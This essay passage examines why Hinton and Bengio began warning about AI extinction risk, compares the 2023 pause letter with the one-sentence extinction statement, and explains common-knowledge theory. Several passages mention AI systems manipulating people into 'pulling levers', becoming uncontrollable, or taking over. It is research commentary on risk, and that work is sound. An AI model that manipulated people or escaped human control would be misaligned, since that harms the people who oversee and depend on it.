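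Hinton objected on Twitter the same day to the suggestion that he had left Google to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. TechPowerUp reported that he also told the BBC his praise of Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

When PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said at Google, Hinton replied that he could have spoken there, but "if you work for a company, you tend to self-censor". Two years later he told The Diary Of A CEO that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety in whatever way he liked. But he said that saying things that might damage his employer "just feels wrong to me", even if he could get away with it.

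Hinton's main reason for leaving was that he was 75, wanted to retire, and was making more mistakes when he programmed. The risks affected only the exact date, because he wanted to speak freely at an MIT Technology Review conference on 3 May. He had already told the BBC in May 2023 that it was time to retire. He also told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle", according to Korn, and appeared on several other programmes within a few days.

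Hinton had spoken about the risk while still at Google, telling CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. If Metz is right that Hinton's view changed in 2022, he held back the full argument for perhaps a year. He did censor himself, but the harm he described would have been to Google, whereas stigma harms the speaker. Hinton had little to fear from stigma at 75, with a Turing Award and ten years of Google pay, though a younger employee might have chosen differently.

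### The colleagues he had not backed

A younger employee at Google also had earlier cases to consider before speaking out. In July 2022 the company fired an engineer who had claimed that one of its AI systems was sentient, saying that he had broken employment and data security policies. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group, wrote a paper with six colleagues on the dangers of large language models, including their tendency to reproduce racist and sexist stereotypes.

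Gebru said the paper had passed Google's usual approval process before managers told her to remove the employees' names from it, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). She set conditions for removing them, said she would consider resigning if the company refused, and sent an email accusing it of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned she no longer had a job. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work, but in 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her departure.

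Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out after Gebru's departure, was upset that Hinton had never used his position of power there to speak up for Gebru. In an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), she said he had the privilege of skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had not interacted with Gebru at Google. He had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views of it. He had told CNN that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over, and he stood by this when Rolling Stone asked. He agreed that bias and discrimination were already happening and needed urgent attention, but he thought that a machine replacing people as the most intelligent beings on Earth was a more serious threat. He told PBS that he did not want to distract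 from other harms. He stressed takeover partly because it threatened every country alike, so even rivals might cooperate to prevent it, as they had to prevent nuclear war.

That answers the question of which danger is greater if both are real. Mitchell's complaint was partly about who had taken a risk by speaking, and she has a point about that. Gebru lost her position in a dispute over a paper on existing harms, while Hinton spoke about a future danger after a friendly resignation. Her case is better evidence than his that people at Google could lose their jobs for raising a danger, although she was not warning about extinction. This comparison doesn't show whether Hinton was right about AGI.

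Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the architecture behind ChatGPT and ran Cohere, a company Hinton had invested in, had a different complaint. He told the Associated Press that talk of AI systems launching nuclear weapons was "not a productive discourse to have", and he thought it harmed practical policy work. Hinton was more worried about manipulation than access to missiles. He said at the MIT conference that machines that could not pull levers themselves could "certainly get us to pull levers".

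### How likely did he think extinction was?

In 2023, Hinton told CBS only that extinction was not inconceivable. In 2024, he explained the 10–20% estimate that people often associate with his departure. His own estimate was above 50%, but other people he took seriously put the risk lower, and he thought 10–20% was plausible after allowing for their opinions. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* dates his remark about the higher estimate to 2024.

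In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades as a sign that he had become more worried. Hinton explained the figure as a compromise between his view and other people's, so it is weak evidence of whether his own fear was growing. In 2025 he called it "just a wild guess", TechSpot reported. The "50-50 chance" in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) was a different estimate, since machines could outsmart people without killing them.

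Hinton's own estimate of the risk is 50%, but he usually says 10–20%. He disclosed both numbers, and it is reasonable to move an uncertain estimate towards those of well-informed colleagues, so the gap is not clear evidence of self-censorship. Readers who see only the lower number may not realize that he had already adjusted it.

### Bengio before ChatGPT

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had no technology company to leave. He was the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award who had not taken a job with a technology giant. He was also willing to criticise AI. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–2018, led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022, and spoke publicly about biased data, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

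Yoshua Bengio accepted the argument of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 but did not change what he worked on. In an essay published in August 2023, he explained that this had seemed reasonable because he had expected human-level AI to be quite different from existing methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it yet. He was glad that somebody was studying the problem, and in the meantime he expected regulation to deal with discrimination and lethal weapons.

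The June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* contains the same objection in the voice of a sceptic, who asks whether anyone could have worked out safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers. "I used to think exactly like this," Bengio replied. Michael Littman had made nearly the same point in 2015 with airbags and cars. Bengio answered that AI, with more than 100 million users, was well past the Wright brothers stage. He argued that researchers could see what the systems did and what they lacked, and that governments needed to start early because they are slow.

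### Looking for failures

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. The incoherent answers he found reassured him, because they suggested that ChatGPT was still poor at what psychologists call system 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. He had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks this ability.

Over the next month or two he grew more impressed. He decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing Turing's test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He had not expected this. ChatGPT made things up and contradicted itself, but it usually managed "the appearance of reasoning". GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at system 2 tasks, although its design had probably not changed much. OpenAI seemed to have trained it for longer, with more computing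 power and more or better data.

This undermined two of his reasons for feeling safe. The systems were now competent enough that he could easily imagine them as a threat. And if scale alone had improved their reasoning, human-level AI might look much like the networks he already knew how to build. Part of his alarm also came from his own laboratory's work. For more than two years, he had been working on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap.

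In June, Bengio said with 95% confidence that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. His earlier range, he said, had been 20 to 100 years. In August he gave the same 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90% confidence. The slight differences suggest that these were rough judgements rather than calculations. He could treat human-level and superhuman AI almost interchangeably because he had accepted Hinton's argument that a machine with human-level abilities would automatically surpass people because of the advantages of digital hardware.

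Bengio argued that ChatGPT had come sooner than he expected, with few new ideas, and that companies were now spending billions on what was still missing. One can object that its fluent language impressed him too much. Rolling Stone reported that the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury and her colleagues called language models "spicy autocorrect". But Bengio agreed in June that fundamental pieces were missing, so he did not think ChatGPT was nearly human. His points are good evidence for a shorter forecast but weaker evidence for catastrophe, which also depends on what the machines try to do and on whether people can stop them.

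### From misuse to loss of control

Bengio moved from optimism to fear of extinction in stages. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, largely because he was worried about misuse, according to his later account. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and someone could cheaply make a harmless one malicious with a little extra training. Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet, showed how easily people could give these systems goals.

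In early May, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but that his main concern was people using AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and attacks on democracy. He described Hinton as a pessimist and himself as more of an optimist, and did not think saying "We're doomed" would help. Later that month he published an essay on how rogue AI systems might arise. As he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

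The *FAQ* followed in June. Bengio wrote it as a debate between a sceptic and a worried person, and said he wanted to clarify the arguments for himself because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He also asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no new regulation:

- *P*<sub>A</sub>: within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
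- *P*<sub>B</sub>: given A, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *P*<sub>C</sub>: given A, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *P*<sub>D</sub>: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

*P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>).

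The middle part of the formula is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Somebody who chose 50%, 50%, 20% and 80% would get 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%. Few people would accept that risk from an aeroplane, yet it comes from giving superhuman AI only even odds and trusting the defences to work four times out of five. The formula treats B and C as independent, so it somewhat overstates the risk if the same careless world would tend to produce both. Bengio also counted outcomes other than extinction as catastrophes, including severe damage to democracy and human rights. The poll is mainly useful for showing people where they disagree.

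In July, Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. On his website, the testimony's title calls for urgent action against AI threats to "democracy, society and national security". The title doesn't mention extinction, but the *FAQ* on the same website had already discussed it, so even if he tailored the title to senators, he was not hiding his larger fear.

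### The psychology of looking away

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio objected that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity around doing something useful for humanity. He meant that he was changing his mind about whether his own research was good for the world.

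Bengio wrote the August essay partly to correct that headline. He said that most people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think that their work may contribute to something terribly destructive, so they tend to brush the thought aside or find a comforting argument. He often thought about his 20-month-old grandson, and some days he wished he could go back to how he had felt before 2023.

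In the summer of 2023, Bengio told Time that it was as if a person had thought they were acting well all their life, and then learned that they had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". According to the magazine, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. This account supports the BBC's report that he was distressed, though he may have disliked its use of the word "lost".

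This part of Bengio's account is the most useful for understanding the years of silence. He had read the argument and found no error in it, but still did not act as if it were true. Believing it fully would have made him feel worse about his work, and that was enough to hold him back without any threat from others. He recognised that the same mechanism can work in the other direction, because someone who has publicly announced a change of mind also has an image to protect. He wrote that his own thinking was probably still biased.

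He also thought that scientists and decision-makers mean different things by caution, and borrowed an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A machine learning researcher who is cautious in Fermi's sense will say little about extinction, even if they aren't afraid to speak.

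### Was it stigma?

| | Hinton | Bengio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier forecast | "No sooner than 2070", said in 2015 | Decades to centuries, as he recalled in 2023 |
| Forecast in 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 5 to 20 years |
| What moved him | PaLM, ChatGPT and the way digital copies share learning | ChatGPT's command of language, GPT-4's reasoning and his own research |
| What had held him back | Belief that the danger was remote, then briefly loyalty to Google | Belief that the danger was remote, and reluctance to doubt his own work |
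| Best evidence | Statements he made at the time | His later recollection |

Hinton and Bengio both greatly shortened their forecasts for AGI and then spoke out fairly soon, Bengio within about four months of ChatGPT's release and Hinton within perhaps a year of changing his mind. Neither fits the clearest pattern of stigma, in which someone holds the same belief for a long time before voicing it. Hinton did have a reason to hold back because of his employer, which Bengio did not.

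Bostrom described the usual kind of stigma in 2015, when he told The New Yorker that academics avoided the subject because they did not want to be associated with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Hinton and Bengio have explained themselves at length, and neither has said that this kept him from speaking out earlier. Bengio did criticise people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, and pointed out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. But he was giving advice for the debate in 2023, and did not say that ridicule had silenced him.

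Stigma may still have contributed indirectly. Bengio wrote that his old reasons for discounting the risk remained common in the AI community. It is easier to ignore a risk when most of the colleagues you respect ignore it too. If some of those colleagues kept quiet out of embarrassment, their silence would have made the comforting arguments look stronger than they were. This is plausible, but neither man's testimony can confirm it.

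Their agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but they had looked at the same few systems, and by August Bengio was citing a talk Hinton had given in Cambridge in May. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw the same evidence and continued to play down the threat. Hinton said LeCun expected people to stay in control because they would build the machines to be obedient. How well a chatbot wrote could not settle this disagreement about control.

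Many researchers in Katja Grace's surveys apparently came to expect AI sooner without becoming more afraid of it. But Hinton already doubted that people could control a superior intelligence, and Bengio had accepted Russell's argument in principle, so expecting AI sooner was enough to alarm them both.

### What they say and do now

Hinton said in June 2025 that his main mission was to warn people how dangerous AI could be. In 2023, he estimated that smarter-than-human AI was five to twenty years away. By the end of 2024, he gave even odds that it would arrive in "between four and 19 years", a year less than his earlier estimate. In April 2025, he said AGI could arrive within ten years, Fortune reported. In the abstract for his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton said he would speculate on why the public is not more scared.

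On the podcast One Decision, Hinton said that he saw no chance of stopping AI development and that the only hope was to make a superintelligence that "doesn't want to get rid of people". This follows from his 2015 example of a baby controlling its mother, which the baby can do only because evolution has made her care. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a session at which he called for international research institutes to work on benevolent AI. When Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 that "most people could die", Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported, under a photograph of Hinton, that leading figures in the field supported Christiano.

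Bengio also changed his research. He told Time in 2023 that he intended to move towards technical work on safety, and that cutting the probability of bad outcomes by a factor of ten would be worth doing even if nobody could bring it to zero. Besides chairing the *International AI Safety Report*, he launched LawZero in June 2025, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that can explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have no reason to pursue the subgoals that worry Hinton.

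## What did the two open letters of 2023 say, and how did they differ?

Yoshua Bengio signed both of the open letters about AI risk that made international news in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton signed only the second. The letters are easy to confuse because they came out nine weeks apart, from non-profits with similar worries, and shared quite a few signers. But the pause letter made an enormous demand in fairly moderate language, while the extinction statement demanded almost nothing, though the word "extinction" was frightening, so a person could consistently sign either one and refuse the other.

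### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is just under 600 words long. The institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference of 2015, dated the letter 22 March, but it became public on 29 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the date Bengio signed.

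The letter describes AI companies "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can understand or reliably control. It then asks whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The last two questions are clearly about AGI, but the letter never uses the word "extinction".

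The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and if the laboratories didn't agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists many measures for developers and policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

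OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter quotes this and adds, "We agree. That point is now." The institute could therefore present its demand as one OpenAI had already partly accepted.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused groups. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor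 Leahy of Conjecture. The later total is uncertain, since a paper from that spring gives more than 50,000 and the institute's page shows 31,810. The larger figure may include unverified signatures, but neither source explains the gap.

Some of the early signatures were false. Somebody shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and people added names "incorrectly and maliciously." This was embarrassing because the letter relied so heavily on who had signed it. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Some of the real signers also publicly qualified their support, and the institute replied that it had never expected all of them to agree with it completely.

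### Why people signed it

For *Why They're Worried*, a course project, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signers to ask what they had meant. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it.

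The signers wanted to slow the race down and thought a public letter might get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield expected a thousand signatures to have an effect only through regulators who noticed them. The signers' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the concentration of power and damage to the environment. Most apparently did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe.

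The sample is small, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. It still shows that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence that someone feared extinction. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that "you weigh it up".

### Was a pause possible?

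Critics said that nobody could enforce a pause, or even define one. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague. In its FAQs, the institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. That is a workable idea, but the institute didn't say what the threshold should be.

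It was harder to verify that no company was secretly training a larger model, because that would require a system for tracking large computing facilities, which was one of the systems the letter called for people to build. The institute conceded that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who had signed the letter, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop too.

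Other critics, including Timnit Gebru, thought that the letter was overblown and drew attention away from existing harms. Her paper on the dangers of large language models is among the research that the letter cites for its "profound risks". The institute replied that AGI was a polarising subject even among scientists and wrote, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." But it maintained that if it was right, the implications for society would be profound.

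Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was "asking for too little". His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in Time on the day the letter appeared, said that a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. But he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. Peter Doocy quoted the article at the White House the next day, to laughter. Yudkowsky's refusal also shows why the names missing from the letter are as hard to interpret as the signatures. Somebody could decline to sign because they thought the danger was imaginary, that a pause would not work, or that six months was far too short.

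The pause never happened.

### One sentence

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that this was the full text.

The preamble is more than three times as long as the one-sentence statement it introduces, and its wording is milder, mentioning only "severe risks". It has two aims, to make discussion easier and to create common knowledge. One list of names could serve both, since each signer sets an example of speaking and adds to a public total.

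David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea for the statement. He had asked in *New Scientist* that April why more experts were not weighing in. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "I initiated a statement", and the Center for AI Safety credits him with proposing a single sentence instead of a longer letter. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the Center says it wrote the statement. These accounts are compatible if Krueger suggested the form and the Center settled the wording.

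Krueger also told the committee that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". No one else who helped to organise the letters said this as plainly. But he said that when he first looked for experts' reasons not to worry, he found that "nobody was really thinking about it", which suggests lack of interest more than fear. He had raised the subject at every opportunity for over a decade and still become a professor at Cambridge. Other researchers may have been less lucky, or may have feared a penalty that seldom came, but he didn't name any.

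Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but might disagree about the particular risks or what to do about them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks said, because it would dilute the message. The pause letter had just run into this problem. Each additional proposal had given readers something else to object to, and even people who signed it disliked much of the text.

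According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. A researcher at one of these companies could therefore have known that Hinton had signed before deciding whether to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that the Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. This avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. One supporter complained that the Center was slow to add new signatures, arguing that an academic would find it more useful to know which colleagues had signed than to know that Hinton had.

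More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and TIME later put the number at more than 500.

### Who signed the extinction statement?

Hinton and Bengio came first on the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signers fell into several groups:

- **Academic AI researchers.** There were more than 100 professors of AI at release. Among the signers were authors of the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence (Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig), deep learning (Bengio and Ian Goodfellow) and reinforcement learning (Andrew Barto).
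- **People at AI companies.** Besides the three chief executives, they included Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief technology officer of Microsoft, Kevin Scott.
- **Researchers in China.** Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed, as did scientists at ByteDance and SenseTime. The Center's newsletter counted signers from more than two dozen countries.
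- **Experts on other dangers.** They included the climate scientist Alan Robock, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, and Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
- **Public figures.** Bill Gates, a former president of Estonia, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the singer Grimes all signed.

The longer list of signatories that the Center for AI Safety published in 2024 includes several people who had earlier treated the subject more cautiously. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, both signed, as did David McAllester, whose group on that panel had proposed telling the public how unlikely "radical outcomes" were. Ray Kurzweil, whom the panel had left out, also signed. David Duvenaud, who had given Vael Gates an interview in 2022 on the understanding that it was anonymous, signed under his own name and title.

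Yann LeCun did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's other leaders. The Decoder pointed out that Meta then had an open-source policy and had produced the LLaMA models. The 2024 list does include one research scientist at Meta AI, Felix Juefei Xu. LeCun had publicly played down the danger, so disbelief is enough to explain why he did not sign. Musk had not signed at release either, although he had worried about AI in public for years and had signed the pause letter. The organisers may not have asked him, or may have preferred headlines about scientists.

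Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He gave no names, and his description does not fit the most famous signers. Altman had already written about the threat to humanity in 2015, and Hinton and Bengio had spoken out in the weeks before the release. It could fit less prominent executives and engineers who were publicly associating themselves with a warning of extinction for the first time. Without dated records of their earlier beliefs, it is impossible to say how many of them were admitting an old worry rather than a new one.

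### The letters side by side

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public from | 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | Just under 600 words | 22 words |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Worst outcome named | Loss of control of civilisation, and replacement by nonhuman minds | Extinction |
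| Comparisons | Human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research, eugenics | Pandemics, nuclear war |
| Signatures at release | More than 1,100 | More than 350 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |
| What a signer commits to | Support for a specific halt, backed by governments if necessary | The belief that the risk deserves serious attention |

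Each letter's comparisons fit its demand. The Future of Life Institute listed cloning, germline changes (which a person's descendants inherit), gain-of-function research (which makes viruses or other organisms more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics as practices that society had already "hit pause" on. The Center for AI Safety's statement compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments try to prevent those disasters while biology and nuclear engineering continue, so an AI company could accept that comparison and keep training models.

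### What the second letter gained and lost

If Altman had signed the pause letter, people would have expected OpenAI to stop its next large training run, and would have called him a hypocrite if it didn't. Signing the extinction statement created no such expectation. This is an obvious reason why many employees of the leading companies signed it when few had signed the pause letter. Critics soon argued that, for the same reason, the signatures meant little or were even good publicity. But people with no company to protect also found the statement easier to accept. Gates had declined to sign the pause letter because he did not think that asking one group to stop would solve the problem, and he could sign the statement without changing his mind about that.

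Leaving out a policy proposal also made the signatures easier to interpret. Someone might have signed the pause letter because they were worried about propaganda, jobs or OpenAI's haste. The extinction statement is about one danger, and it uses the word "extinction", which researchers had avoided for years. It is much less open to interpretation than the phrase "potential pitfalls" in the 2015 open letter.

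The one-sentence statement still leaves some room for interpretation. Within days the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction". His reading is odd but possible, because the statement presents all three risks as similar in scale, and neither a pandemic nor a nuclear war would be likely to kill everyone.

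The sentence also gives no probability. Hinton later said he put the risk above 50%, but someone who put it at 1% could have signed just as sincerely. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, which is more than enough to justify a place beside pandemics. The list therefore shows that several hundred people thought the risk was worth reducing, but not how likely they thought it was.

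The signers also did not give a date, a mechanism or a remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that they had not identified the particular risks or who should be responsible for dealing with them. Nello Cristianini, the professor who asked for specifics in Freethink, thought that such wording was bound to cause alarm. But a longer text would have lost signers, because they disagreed about those details. The Center's newsletter had covered Bengio's essay on how rogue AI might arise shortly before the release, so an explanation was available, but the signers had not endorsed it.

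Politicians also had nothing to lose by agreeing with the statement. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Karine Jean-Pierre, who had laughed at Doocy's question in March, said when asked about the statement that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. She was more solemn this time, but her answer was much like the policy answers she had given in March.

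The statement's backers had more specific plans of their own. Roose reported that Altman favoured licences for companies that build the largest models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. In the week after the release, the Center for AI Safety supported making developers legally liable for harm their systems cause. Krueger has since asked Canada's parliament to make an international slowdown or pause its top foreign policy priority, and suggested that countries could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

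## How can a signed sentence make people willing to speak?

The Center for AI Safety hoped that its one-sentence statement would create common knowledge of how many experts took the worst risks of AI seriously. In everyday speech, common knowledge is something most people know, but philosophers and game theorists use the term more strictly. In their sense, a fact that every researcher in the world knows might still not be common knowledge. The difference helps explain how publishing a list of names could change what people were willing to say, even if it changed no reader's mind about AI.

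### Knowing a fact and knowing that others know it

Suppose every student in a class has heard that the lecturer will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), which gives this example, calls this "mutual knowledge". If one student then says aloud that the lecturer will be late, nobody learns anything new about the lecturer. But everyone now knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes the fact common knowledge.

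The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in his 1969 book *Convention*, and Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a paper of only four pages, gave it a mathematical form. Write K(E) for the claim that everyone in a group knows some fact E. Then E is common knowledge in the group if all of these hold:

K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))), …

Mutual knowledge is just the first item in the series.

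Nobody can think through an endless series, and Lewis did not suppose that anyone does. He required only that people have reason to believe each step, whether or not they bother to work it out. A single public event A, such as a student speaking up in front of the class, can give them that reason if:

1. everyone knows that A happened;
2. anyone who knows that A happened can infer that everyone knows it;
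3. anyone who knows that A happened can infer E.

People must also know that the others draw the same conclusions from A as they do.

The second and third items in the series can make a practical difference. In an old puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. If there are just two diners, both messy, each already knows that at least one face is messy because she can see the other's. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped it off. Neither moves at the first ring. At the second, both wipe their faces, because each has worked out that the other would have done so at the first ring if she had seen a clean face. Both already knew that at least one face was messy, but until the cook announced it, neither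 could be sure that the other knew.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who published a book on common knowledge in 2025, prefers the story of the emperor's new clothes. In *How Common Knowledge Shapes the World*, Pinker (2025) says that the boy who called the emperor naked "wasn't telling them anything they didn't already know", but he made sure that everyone knew what the others knew, and the crowd went from deference to scorn. The story fits AI imperfectly, because nobody can see the probability of extinction the way the crowd could see that the emperor was naked. A signature could make it common knowledge that Hinton was worried, but not that he was right about the risk.

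### Acting only if others do

Common knowledge is most useful in what game theorists call a coordination problem, where each person wants to act only if others act too. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) gives the example of two colleagues on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to invite them for a drink, and each would like to go, but only if the other does. If one of them hears the shout but can't see whether the other has heard it, he stays on the bus. Even if he sees her look up, he may stay, because he doesn't know whether she has seen him. If they make eye contact, they both get off.

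Chwe uses this idea to explain public ceremonies. People are more willing to support a ruler, or a rebellion, if others do. A royal procession shows each onlooker both the king and all the other people watching him. In 1984, the Macintosh had hardly any software and could not easily exchange data with other computers, so it was worth buying only if other people bought it too. Apple launched it in a commercial during that year's Super Bowl, when viewers knew that a huge audience was watching with them.

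One of Chwe's examples is particularly similar to the extinction statement. A gay man named George came out to his friends one at a time and asked the first two not to discuss it with anyone until he had told the others himself. For a while, all his friends knew but it was still a secret, because none of them could mention it to the others. Dan Hendrycks called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had confided their fears. On Chwe's account the comparison is quite exact, because someone who had heard such a fear in confidence could not raise it with a third person until the list of signatories appeared.

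People can also prefer to keep things vague. According to New Books Network's summary of Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, people go to great lengths to avoid common knowledge. A doctoral student and her supervisor might each know that the other is worried about AGI and both be glad not to mention it, because an open conversation would force the supervisor to take a position.

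However, speaking about AGI risk may not be purely a coordination problem. Chwe distinguishes coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each person would rather leave the work to others no matter how many take part. A worried researcher might prefer that Hinton and Bengio give all the interviews. Common knowledge would not make that researcher speak, but an easier way to speak might, and confirming a signature by email is much easier than giving a lecture on extinction.

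### Reputation against integrity

People who share a worry can differ in how many others must speak up before they do. The economist Timur Kuran developed an explanation while studying why revolutions take the world by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so nobody can tell how little support the government has.

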